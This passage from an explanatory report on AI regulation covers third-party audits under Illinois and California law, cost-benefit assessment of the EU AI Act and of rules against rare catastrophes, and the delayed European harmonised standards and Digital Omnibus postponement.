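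Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but the engrossed text doesn't say who should judge this before the audit starts. Two audit firms could apply very different standards, and a developer could choose the more lenient firm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a study to prepare for accreditation bodies, which would check that certifiers judge AI systems consistently. California's registry and criteria could partly serve this purpose for Illinois too, but the registry may open a year after the first Illinois audits.

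Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the state agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft of the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees that high would keep out universities and small non-profits, which are among the most likely sources of independent auditors.

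Another problem is that the audited company pays the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if someone else does. By that definition, the auditors in Illinois will be external, even though the law calls them third parties. Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, and the engrossed Illinois text also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

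These rules prevent direct bribes, but auditors still want to be hired again. An auditing firm with five clients that pay equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left after a critical report. The final version of AB 1405 is also weaker here than an earlier draft, which banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A state could reduce the pressure by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer, or by making developers change auditors every few years, though frequent changes might be hard to arrange with so few qualified firms.

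An auditor's conclusions also depend on what it can see. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them put their own questions to a model and record its answers. This access reveals little about the developer's secrets, and the results clearly come from the model. But it can't show whether the developer followed good practice, so an auditor checking compliance also needs internal records.

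The Illinois law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The engrossed text doesn't mention questioning the model, so an auditor might have to argue that doing so is necessary. The text lets developers insist that auditors read documents on the premises and take no copies or notes. These restrictions protect secrets that a rival or a foreign government might steal, but they make it harder to check the auditor's work afterwards.

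Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the law's presumption decides who has to prove what. Suppose a developer made 300 decisions under its safety framework and 15 of them broke it. An auditor who examined 30 decisions at random would miss all 15 violations about one time in five, and the developer would then pass if the law presumes compliance. A regulator that found this error rate unacceptable could calculate how many decisions the auditor should examine and write that number into the rules.

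### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could keep up with model development better than yearly audits can. They could follow a model during training and raise concerns weeks before release, while a yearly audit might cover a model that is already months old.

The arrangement is voluntary, so a company could end it or restrict what the evaluators see. Evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may also adopt the staff's view of which risks matter. American aviation regulators face a similar problem when they let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft.

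A regulator would benefit most if the evaluators were free to report a breach to it. SB 53 forbids a developer from using contracts to silence its "covered employees", but an evaluator who works for an outside organisation may not be an employee of the developer. The EU's whistleblower channel is open to contractors, so that evaluator could probably use it. Elsewhere, the hosting agreement would need to name the authority that the evaluators may contact without the company's permission.

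## Estimating costs and benefits before a rule is adopted

A standard can be technically, politically and administratively feasible and still cost more than it is worth. Governments check for this with a regulatory impact assessment, in which officials estimate a rule's effects before adopting it and compare them with the effects of the alternatives. Officials also have to write down assumptions that the three feasibility judgments depend on, such as how many companies the rule will cover.

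### The steps of an assessment

The OECD's 2012 recommendation on regulatory policy asks governments to start this work early, while they can still decide not to regulate. In the European Union, the Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines call for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects. American federal agencies follow Executive Order 12866, which requires a full analysis of rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to doing it. (The Trump administration restored the 2003 version of the circular in 2025.)

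The three sets of guidance differ in wording but ask for much the same steps. For a rule that requires outside tests before a model's release, they might look like this:

| Step | Question | Criterion it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What harm could an untested model cause, and why don't developers prevent it already? | Technical soundness |
| Baseline | How much testing would developers do without the rule? | Technical soundness |
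| Options | Would publishing test results, or a voluntary scheme, achieve as much? | All three |
| Costs | What would the tests, the staff time and the later release cost? | Administrative workability, for the regulator's share |
| Benefits | How much would the tests reduce the chance or size of the harm? | Technical soundness |
| Distribution | Who pays, and could a small developer afford it? | Political acceptability |
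| Enforcement | Who checks the tests, and with what powers and staff? | Administrative workability |
| Review | Which figures would show, three years later, whether the rule worked? | Technical soundness and administrative workability |

Political acceptability gets the least attention. An assessment can identify the losers, who are likely to oppose the rule, but it doesn't count votes.

The baseline matters because only changes from it count as costs or benefits of a rule. If a developer already spends $8 million of the $10 million that a rule would require, the rule costs it $2 million. Likewise, the rule's benefits don't include those of tests that the developer was going to run anyway.

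A cost-benefit assessment doesn't always determine whether a rule is adopted. Congress can tell an agency not to weigh costs against benefits, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had done so with the "to the extent feasible" clause for workplace hazards. Legislatures are also mostly free to skip the assessment because the American requirements bind agencies, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act needed a full impact assessment before it passed.

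### The Commission's assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. It compared five options and estimated the most that each could cost companies by 2025:

| Option | Meeting the requirements | Proving compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | €0 |
| 2. Separate rules for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
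| 3. Mandatory rules for high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems | €100 million to €500 million, and up to €3 billion if others join | Slightly above €100 million |
| 4. Mandatory rules for all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. Its summary gives the reason as proportionate safeguards at the lowest cost.

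These totals rest on an estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk system. The underlying numbers came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels research institute CEPS wrote with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. They imagined an average AI system worth €170,000 and estimated the cost of meeting each of five requirements. The Commission used only three of the five in its headline figure:

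| Requirement | Cost per system | What the Commission did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because a competent company would pay for this anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Listed separately as a cost to the system's users |

All five add up to €29,277, or 17 percent of the system's value. The three the Commission counted come to €10,780. It then subtracted about a third for work companies would do without the law, which left €6,000 to €7,000. The Commission called this 4 to 5 percent of the system's value, although it is closer to 3.5 to 4 percent.

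The subtraction for robustness is the most questionable for a safety rule. Companies test whether their products work, but the study's figure also covered security testing and tests against deliberate attacks, which a company might well skip unless required to do them.

The support study used its own allowance for existing practice and estimated the cost at €18,629 per system. It also assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside examination, whereas the Commission expected most developers to check their own systems. The study's upper estimate for 2025, which counted 10 percent of systems as high-risk, was €1.45 billion, more than twice the Commission's maximum for option 3.

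Many of the inputs were rough. The study priced labour at €32 an hour, which most experts at its own workshop considered too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the cost of the five requirements to at least €40,000. The 10 percent share was also an assumption, and the study acknowledged that the real share was unknown.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the European Commission's assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020, partly because it didn't show how large the costs would be for the systems covered. The board approved the second draft in March 2021, but the Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) objected that this draft did not clearly justify its cost levels or give their sources. It also asked for an explanation of where the figures differed from the support study.

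The draft's table of benefits contained no amounts. It described the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", and greater trust in AI as "not directly quantifiable". The Commission could therefore show that option 3+ was cheaper than option 4, but could not show that either was worth its cost.

### The dispute over €31 billion

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

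CEPS replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which argued that Mueller had probably multiplied CEPS's 17 percent figure by all European AI investment. That would be wrong because the main duties covered only high-risk systems and many companies already did part of the work.

The study's tables bear this out. Its upper estimates for 2021 to 2025, with every AI system covered and no allowance for existing practice, add up to €31.3 billion. Changing those two assumptions changes the total enormously:

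| Share of AI systems covered | Allowance for existing practice | Cost of meeting the requirements, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | No | €31.3 billion |
| 35 percent | No | €11.0 billion |
| 35 percent | Yes | €8.5 billion |
| 10 percent | Yes | €2.4 billion |

The 35 percent figure comes from Mueller, who told Tech Monitor that the sectors containing high-risk uses made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, and that the Commission's 10 percent was arbitrary. CEPS answered that the law covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not a timetabling program. CEPS is right about this, but Mueller had a point that nobody knew the true share and that regulators could later add to the list of high-risk uses. Even so, using his 35 percent share gives at most about a third of his headline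 figure.

Mueller also objected to the allowance for existing practice. He asked why the law was necessary if companies already made their systems accurate and robust. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and rights to companies' good will. They could both be right, but about different companies. A careful company gains little from the rule and pays little for it, while a careless one pays the full €10,733 for robustness. Averaging the two obscures the rule's effect on the careless companies it was meant to change.

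A second disagreement concerned quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it builds and checks its products. The support study estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get a first product assessed, plus €71,400 a year. Mueller reported a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business, apparently by adding the top of that range to the yearly cost. The study's estimates came from two interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees. Six of the 11 respondents at the workshop thought these were the most realistic figures available.

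Commission staff left out the cost of quality systems because most AI companies already had them, and said that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That may be reasonable for the total, but it is a poor reason to leave the cost out of the analysis of small companies. A start-up with one €170,000 product could pay more for its quality system than for the product. The Commission put the average yearly value added of a small or medium-sized company at €174,000. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, criticised the assessment for neglecting new companies that would have to build a quality system from scratch.

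The €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE published an article headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). The text of the article gives the group's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act. Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and cites the support study for the lower figure. In the study, €319,000 was the top of the range for a company of that size with no quality system. For a company that already had one, as many makers of medical devices do, the range was €159,000 to €202,000.

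None of these forecasts can yet be compared with actual results. They covered the years up to 2025, and the duties on high-risk systems had not begun to apply by then.

### Models that arrived after the assessment

The 2021 assessment is not useful for estimating the cost of regulating frontier models, because the proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added those during negotiations, after ChatGPT made such models famous. An agreement between the EU's institutions requires Parliament and the Council to assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate.

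The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), an outside study, filled part of the gap by estimating the cost of Parliament's draft duties as a share of the total investment in building a general-purpose model. That is a more sensible basis for comparison than the €170,000 system, since €170,000 would run a large training cluster for less than a day. But the analysis appeared in December 2023, the month negotiators reached their deal.

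The Commission's estimate of the regulator's staffing needs also became outdated. It had expected European coordination to take about 10 full-time staff, but its AI Office now has more than 140.

### Two American estimates

A rule can cost very little if it applies to few companies. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters, to report to its Bureau of Industry and Security. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes these clusters as those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second.

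The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required quarterly reports on current work and plans for the next six months. The Bureau wanted to know how companies protected their models from theft and what their tests for dangerous capabilities had found. A company that stopped meeting the conditions would have to confirm seven times in a row that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting.

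The Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought at most 15 companies met the thresholds. That is about 333 hours per company, or 83 hours per report. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million a year. The figure is low because it covers reporting but not testing. A rule that made companies run the tests would cost far more, and companies that had done little testing would have had little to report. In January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the quarterly reports never became compulsory.

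California's privacy agency had the opposite experience. State law requires an economic assessment of any regulation with an expected impact above $50 million. In 2024 the agency assessed a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, such as those made by software that screens job applicants. It estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, including roughly $834 million for the automated-decision rules.

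The agency then narrowed the final rules to software that replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgement. The earlier draft had also covered software that substantially helped a person decide. The agency also dropped its rules on behavioural advertising. Its staff now estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost $143 million in the first year, and that 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

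The cost estimate was probably not the only reason the agency retreated, since Governor Newsom and business groups had also pressed it to. The $691 million saving came mostly from covering fewer businesses, so people dealing with the businesses no longer covered lost the rule's protection. That loss is much harder to express in dollars. When an assessment puts a dollar figure on the costs but only describes the benefits, narrowing the rule will almost always look like an improvement.

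### Why rare catastrophes are hard to assess

Officials can use past cases to estimate the benefit of a rule that addresses a common harm. If a city has 400 serious accidents a year at unlit junctions, and lighting prevented a quarter of such accidents elsewhere, they can estimate that lighting would prevent about 100 a year. They have no comparable data for a catastrophe that has never happened.

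The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly probability as high as 26 percent. The calculation assumes the risk stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely when the models keep changing.

Officials can ask experts instead, but the range of answers may be too wide to help. Suppose experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss range from 0.01 to 1 percent, and a rule would halve that chance. The rule's expected benefit is between $5 million and $500 million a year. If the rule costs $100 million a year, these estimates don't show whether its benefits exceed its cost.

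The review step fails too. If a rule cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the chance of a decade without one would rise from 98 to 99 percent, so a reviewer could not tell from ten years without a catastrophe whether the rule had any effect. The reviewer would have to use indirect evidence, such as the number of dangerous faults that testers found before release.

### Break-even analysis

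In a break-even analysis, an agency calculates how large a rule's benefit would have to be to justify its cost, instead of estimating the benefit. Readers then judge whether a benefit that large is plausible. Circular A-4 recommends this method when an agency can't put a money value on important effects. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where the department also lacks reliable probabilities.

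Suppose that a rule costs *C* a year and that the catastrophe it guards against would cause a loss *L*. If the rule lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by Δ*p*, the expected benefit is Δ*p* × *L*, so the rule pays for itself when

Δ*p* > *C* / *L*.

A rule costing $100 million a year against a loss of $100 billion must reduce the yearly probability by at least 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The required reduction, in percentage points, changes with both figures:

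| Yearly cost | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $100 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The $1 billion column corresponds roughly to the smallest catastrophe that SB 53 covers. A rule that costs $100 million a year and is aimed only at events of that size would have to prevent one every ten years to break even. The Commerce Department's proposal, at $1 million a year, would have broken even by lowering the annual chance of a $100 billion loss by one in 100,000.

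Whether a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is plausible depends first on the baseline. If the yearly probability is 1 percent, the rule has to remove a tenth of the risk, and if it is 0.2 percent, half. If it is 0.05 percent, even a rule that eliminated the risk would cost more than its benefits are worth.

The earlier formula for the harm a model adds can help with this judgement. If ten groups a year try to build a weapon and a model raises each group's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, the model adds about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance that at least one group succeeds. A safeguard that prevented half of this increase would just break even.

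The threshold depends only on the cost and the assumed loss, so an ineffective rule has the same threshold as an effective one that costs the same. A favourable result therefore does not show that the rule will achieve the reduction. Evidence that the safeguard works has to come from the tests of technical soundness.

Breaking even also doesn't show that the rule is the best one available. If a $10 million rule would cut the probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.09 percentage points and a $100 million rule would cut it by 0.11, both would pay for themselves. But the extra $90 million would buy only 0.02 points, worth $20 million. Analysts can also credit the same reduction to several rules. Three $100 million rules would together need to lower the probability by 0.3 points to break even, which is impossible if it starts at 0.2 percent.

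The calculation also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more than that to avoid a disaster from which a society might not recover. *C* should also include the benefits people lose when a rule delays a useful model, which could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. Neither adjustment determines who should pay.

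### When a government skips the assessment

The European Commission's rules let it skip an impact assessment for urgent proposals but did not define urgency. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concerns three sets of proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy, for which the Commission used this exception.

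The Commission's reasons for claiming urgency ranged from its leaders' changing political priorities to farmers' protests. The Ombudsman observed that, on that reading, anything could count as urgent if the Commission's leaders decided so. The Commission had also kept poor records of who approved the exemptions and had given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. In November 2025, the Ombudsman found that these and other failings together amounted to maladministration.

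She closed the cases on 23 June 2026 without being fully satisfied. The Commission had promised to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions, and to publish its evidence within three months of adopting a proposal. In April it had also listed four factors for judging urgency: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last could cover nearly any proposal a commissioner wants quickly. The organisations that had complained pointed out that three months may be too late, because urgent laws can pass within months.

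Assessing a rule before adopting it delays its benefits. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.3 percentage points. Its expected net benefit is $200 million a year, so delaying it six months for an assessment would forgo $100 million. The delay would still be worthwhile if it gave officials a one-in-four chance of finding a change worth $500 million, since that chance is worth $125 million. Without an assessment, though, nobody has written down the figures needed to judge whether skipping it to save time was justified.

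The Digital Omnibus on AI, the November 2025 proposal that led to the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties, also had no full impact assessment, though the Ombudsman's finding did not cover it. The Commission described the changes as targeted and technical, and published a staff working document instead. The Commission faced a deadline, because the duties were due to apply in August 2026 and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But for a full assessment, it would still have had to compare the delay with other remedies and consider what harm high-risk systems might do in the extra months.

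## Europe's late technical standards for AI

The missing standards that prompted the Digital Omnibus were meant to specify how companies could meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that keeps a lift or medical device safe. Frontier models as such aren't in this category and are covered by separate duties. But the high-risk standards are a good test of how long it takes to turn a broad legal duty on AI into something an inspector can check.

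### From a broad requirement to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, but it doesn't specify how accurate a program for ranking job applicants has to be. The EU has divided the work in this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", and technical standards supply the detail. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

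1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A committee writes the standard by consensus. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021.
3. Anyone may comment on the finished draft during a public enquiry, and then the members of CEN and CENELEC vote on it.
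4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and the request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard that has passed all four steps is a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

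Suppose a standard required makers of hiring software to test it on at least 5,000 applications and set a maximum difference between its error rates for men and women. A company whose software passed would be presumed to comply with the law. Without the standard, the company would have to choose its own sample and limit and persuade an inspector that both were good enough. It may do this even when a standard exists, because following one is voluntary. Small companies depend most on the standards because, as Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* points out, they seldom have the money to develop their own tests.

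### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked for standards on data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original and extended deadlines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
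| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds faults |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
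| October 2026 | The Commission publishes the reference to the first standard |

The only finished standard, EN 18286:2026, covers companies' internal quality management systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. A company that follows it still has to work out how to meet the Act's requirements on data or accuracy. In October 2026 the other standards were still under development.

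Europe's AI standards are slow relative to their deadlines, but not relative to other European standards, which take six years on average by the Commission's estimate, according to Gândul. The quality management standard took 41 months from the first request. The original deadline had allowed 23 months for the whole set, about a third of the average for a single standard. If the remaining standards take six years from May 2023, they will arrive in May 2029, after every high-risk duty has begun to apply.

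### Why the standards were late

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with "the challenges being faced within JTC 21". It didn't name the challenges, but the rest of its reply shows several causes of the delay.

One reason for the delay is that the experts had to draft the standards while legislators could still change the law's requirements. The first request for standards came 13 months before Parliament and the Council signed the Act.

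Measurable requirements are also hard to write. In the review of February 2025, about a dozen officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. They judged the standards against a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed, which calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively. These two criteria are much the same as the first and third tests of technical soundness. Few tests of AI meet them easily, and METR's three figures for one model's time horizon would not.

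Using an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, might have saved time. Published in 2023, it describes a management system for organisations that use or develop AI. But the Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and its definition of "risk" differed too much from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. For example, a company could manage the first kind of risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, without reducing the risk of harm to people.

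The consensus procedure probably made precise wording harder to agree on. If a consumer group wants a limit on error rates and a software company objects to any number, the easiest compromise is to require an "appropriate" rate. Both sides can accept that, but it is as vague as the law, and the Commission's reviewers would have to reject it.

A shortage of experts may also have contributed to the delay, although the Commission did not give it as a cause. The work requires people who understand both AI and standards and can attend meetings for years. The Commission acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers and small companies struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a lack of skills in standardisation.

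*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation in autumn 2026 to replace the 2012 one. According to Gândul, the Commission wants to cut the average time a standard takes from six years to four and make about 3,650 harmonised standards free to read. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the proposal is unlikely to help the AI standards much.

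### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

By November 2025 the first high-risk duties were nine months away and no standard was ready. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission wanted to link the new dates to the availability of standards. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the aim was to have standards, specifications and guidelines in place before the duties applied. According to TRT World, she told reporters that the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules".

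Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but set fixed dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. (The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is before either vote.) The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

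Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states' slow progress in setting up authorities to enforce the rules. It concludes that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs too much to be justified.

Fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's original idea of starting a duty only when its standard is ready. That idea gives companies that dislike the duty a reason to prolong the drafting, and some of them have experts on the committee. A fixed date removes much of that incentive, but only if companies believe that legislators, who have already moved it once, won't move it again.

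The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It preferred to issue guidance, which is quicker to write but gives no presumption of conformity.

Some critics think more time does not address the real problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, companies will raise the same complaints in 2027, even if the standards are ready.

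### Systems sold before the deadline

Other critics object that the delay leaves more systems outside the Act. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless someone later changes its design significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that hiring software that goes on sale before 2 December 2027, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

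Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole and warned that it rewards companies for selling their riskiest systems early, since those systems come with the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also expected companies to rush to market.

They made these objections in April 2026, before the Omnibus passed, but the final text kept the exemption. According to its preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system may keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold hiring software to a single employer in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new customers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, would still apply.

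The exemption was in the original Act, so the Omnibus only gave companies longer to use it. Its effect will depend on how often companies redesign their products. Software changes more often than lifts do, and replacing the AI model inside a hiring tool would probably count as a significant change. But the company makes that judgement first, and an authority may never hear about it. The rule also gives companies a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system safer, because a redesign would bring the system under the Act.

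### Who writes the standards

National standards bodies appoint the experts who sit on JTC 21. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, and five of them work in the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts, but they can't vote and don't write the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts, according to a questionnaire from March 2025. That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't measure how much time each expert can spend on drafting. An independent expert might also be a consultant with clients in the industry, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients.

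Groups outside the industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. That group produced the only finished standard. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these organisations modest funding for their work on standards. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, which has to cover every subject from toys to AI.

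Outsiders can't check who has the most influence because most of the records are confidential. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC also keep their working documents confidential and charge for the finished standards.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She relied partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court described how the Commission must monitor the drafting of harmonised standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose those requested in that case.

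The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before then, and that disclosing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This is a plausible reading of the judgments, but it would mean that the public could see how the experts reached a rule only when it was too late to influence them, if at all. The public enquiry partly compensates by letting anyone comment on a finished draft, though not on the arguments behind it.

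The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude every company that makes AI systems. This is a good argument against the ban but a weaker one against requiring disclosure, since experts could name their employers and still take part.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not satisfied, and in April she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had the legal power to require more transparency from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). On 27 November she called on the Commission to ensure more transparency in the work on AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's requests are not legally binding, so the Commission decides whether to act on them.

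### The faster route for general-purpose models

The Commission used a different method for general-purpose models. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, and about 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others could comment. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the final text appeared a little over nine months later, on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

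The Code was quicker mainly because the 13 experts could decide after hearing objections, without consensus among the participants or a vote of national standards bodies. The companies it was meant for could decline to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

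Signing the Code gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard would. A developer can cite the Code as evidence that it meets its duties, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume compliance. That presumption comes only from a standard that has been formally requested, drafted by a recognised organisation and published in the Official Journal. The Digital Omnibus left this unchanged. It removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through a formal implementing act, and its preamble describes the codes as having "limited legal effect".

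The Code may also be less precise because it was written quickly. More than a year after it appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave guidance on interpreting just one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Code names four such responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. According to the report, these most needed clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist for developers. Developers that signed the Code in 2025 had to divide up the responsibilities without this checklist.

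By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so no developer could yet gain a presumption of conformity for such a model. If the Commission had made the request that month and the work had taken the average six years, the standards would have arrived in late 2032. Even four years would be a long time in AI, where one difficult mathematics test remained useful for 14 months.

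### The case on each criterion

The evidence on technical soundness is mixed. The Commission enforced a demanding definition of a checkable requirement and rejected a ready-made standard that would have let it nominally meet its deadline. But the one standard to pass concerns a company's procedures. An inspector can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing accuracy without learning whether its product is accurate. The unfinished standards on accuracy, robustness and data will be a better test of whether the Act's requirements are measurable.

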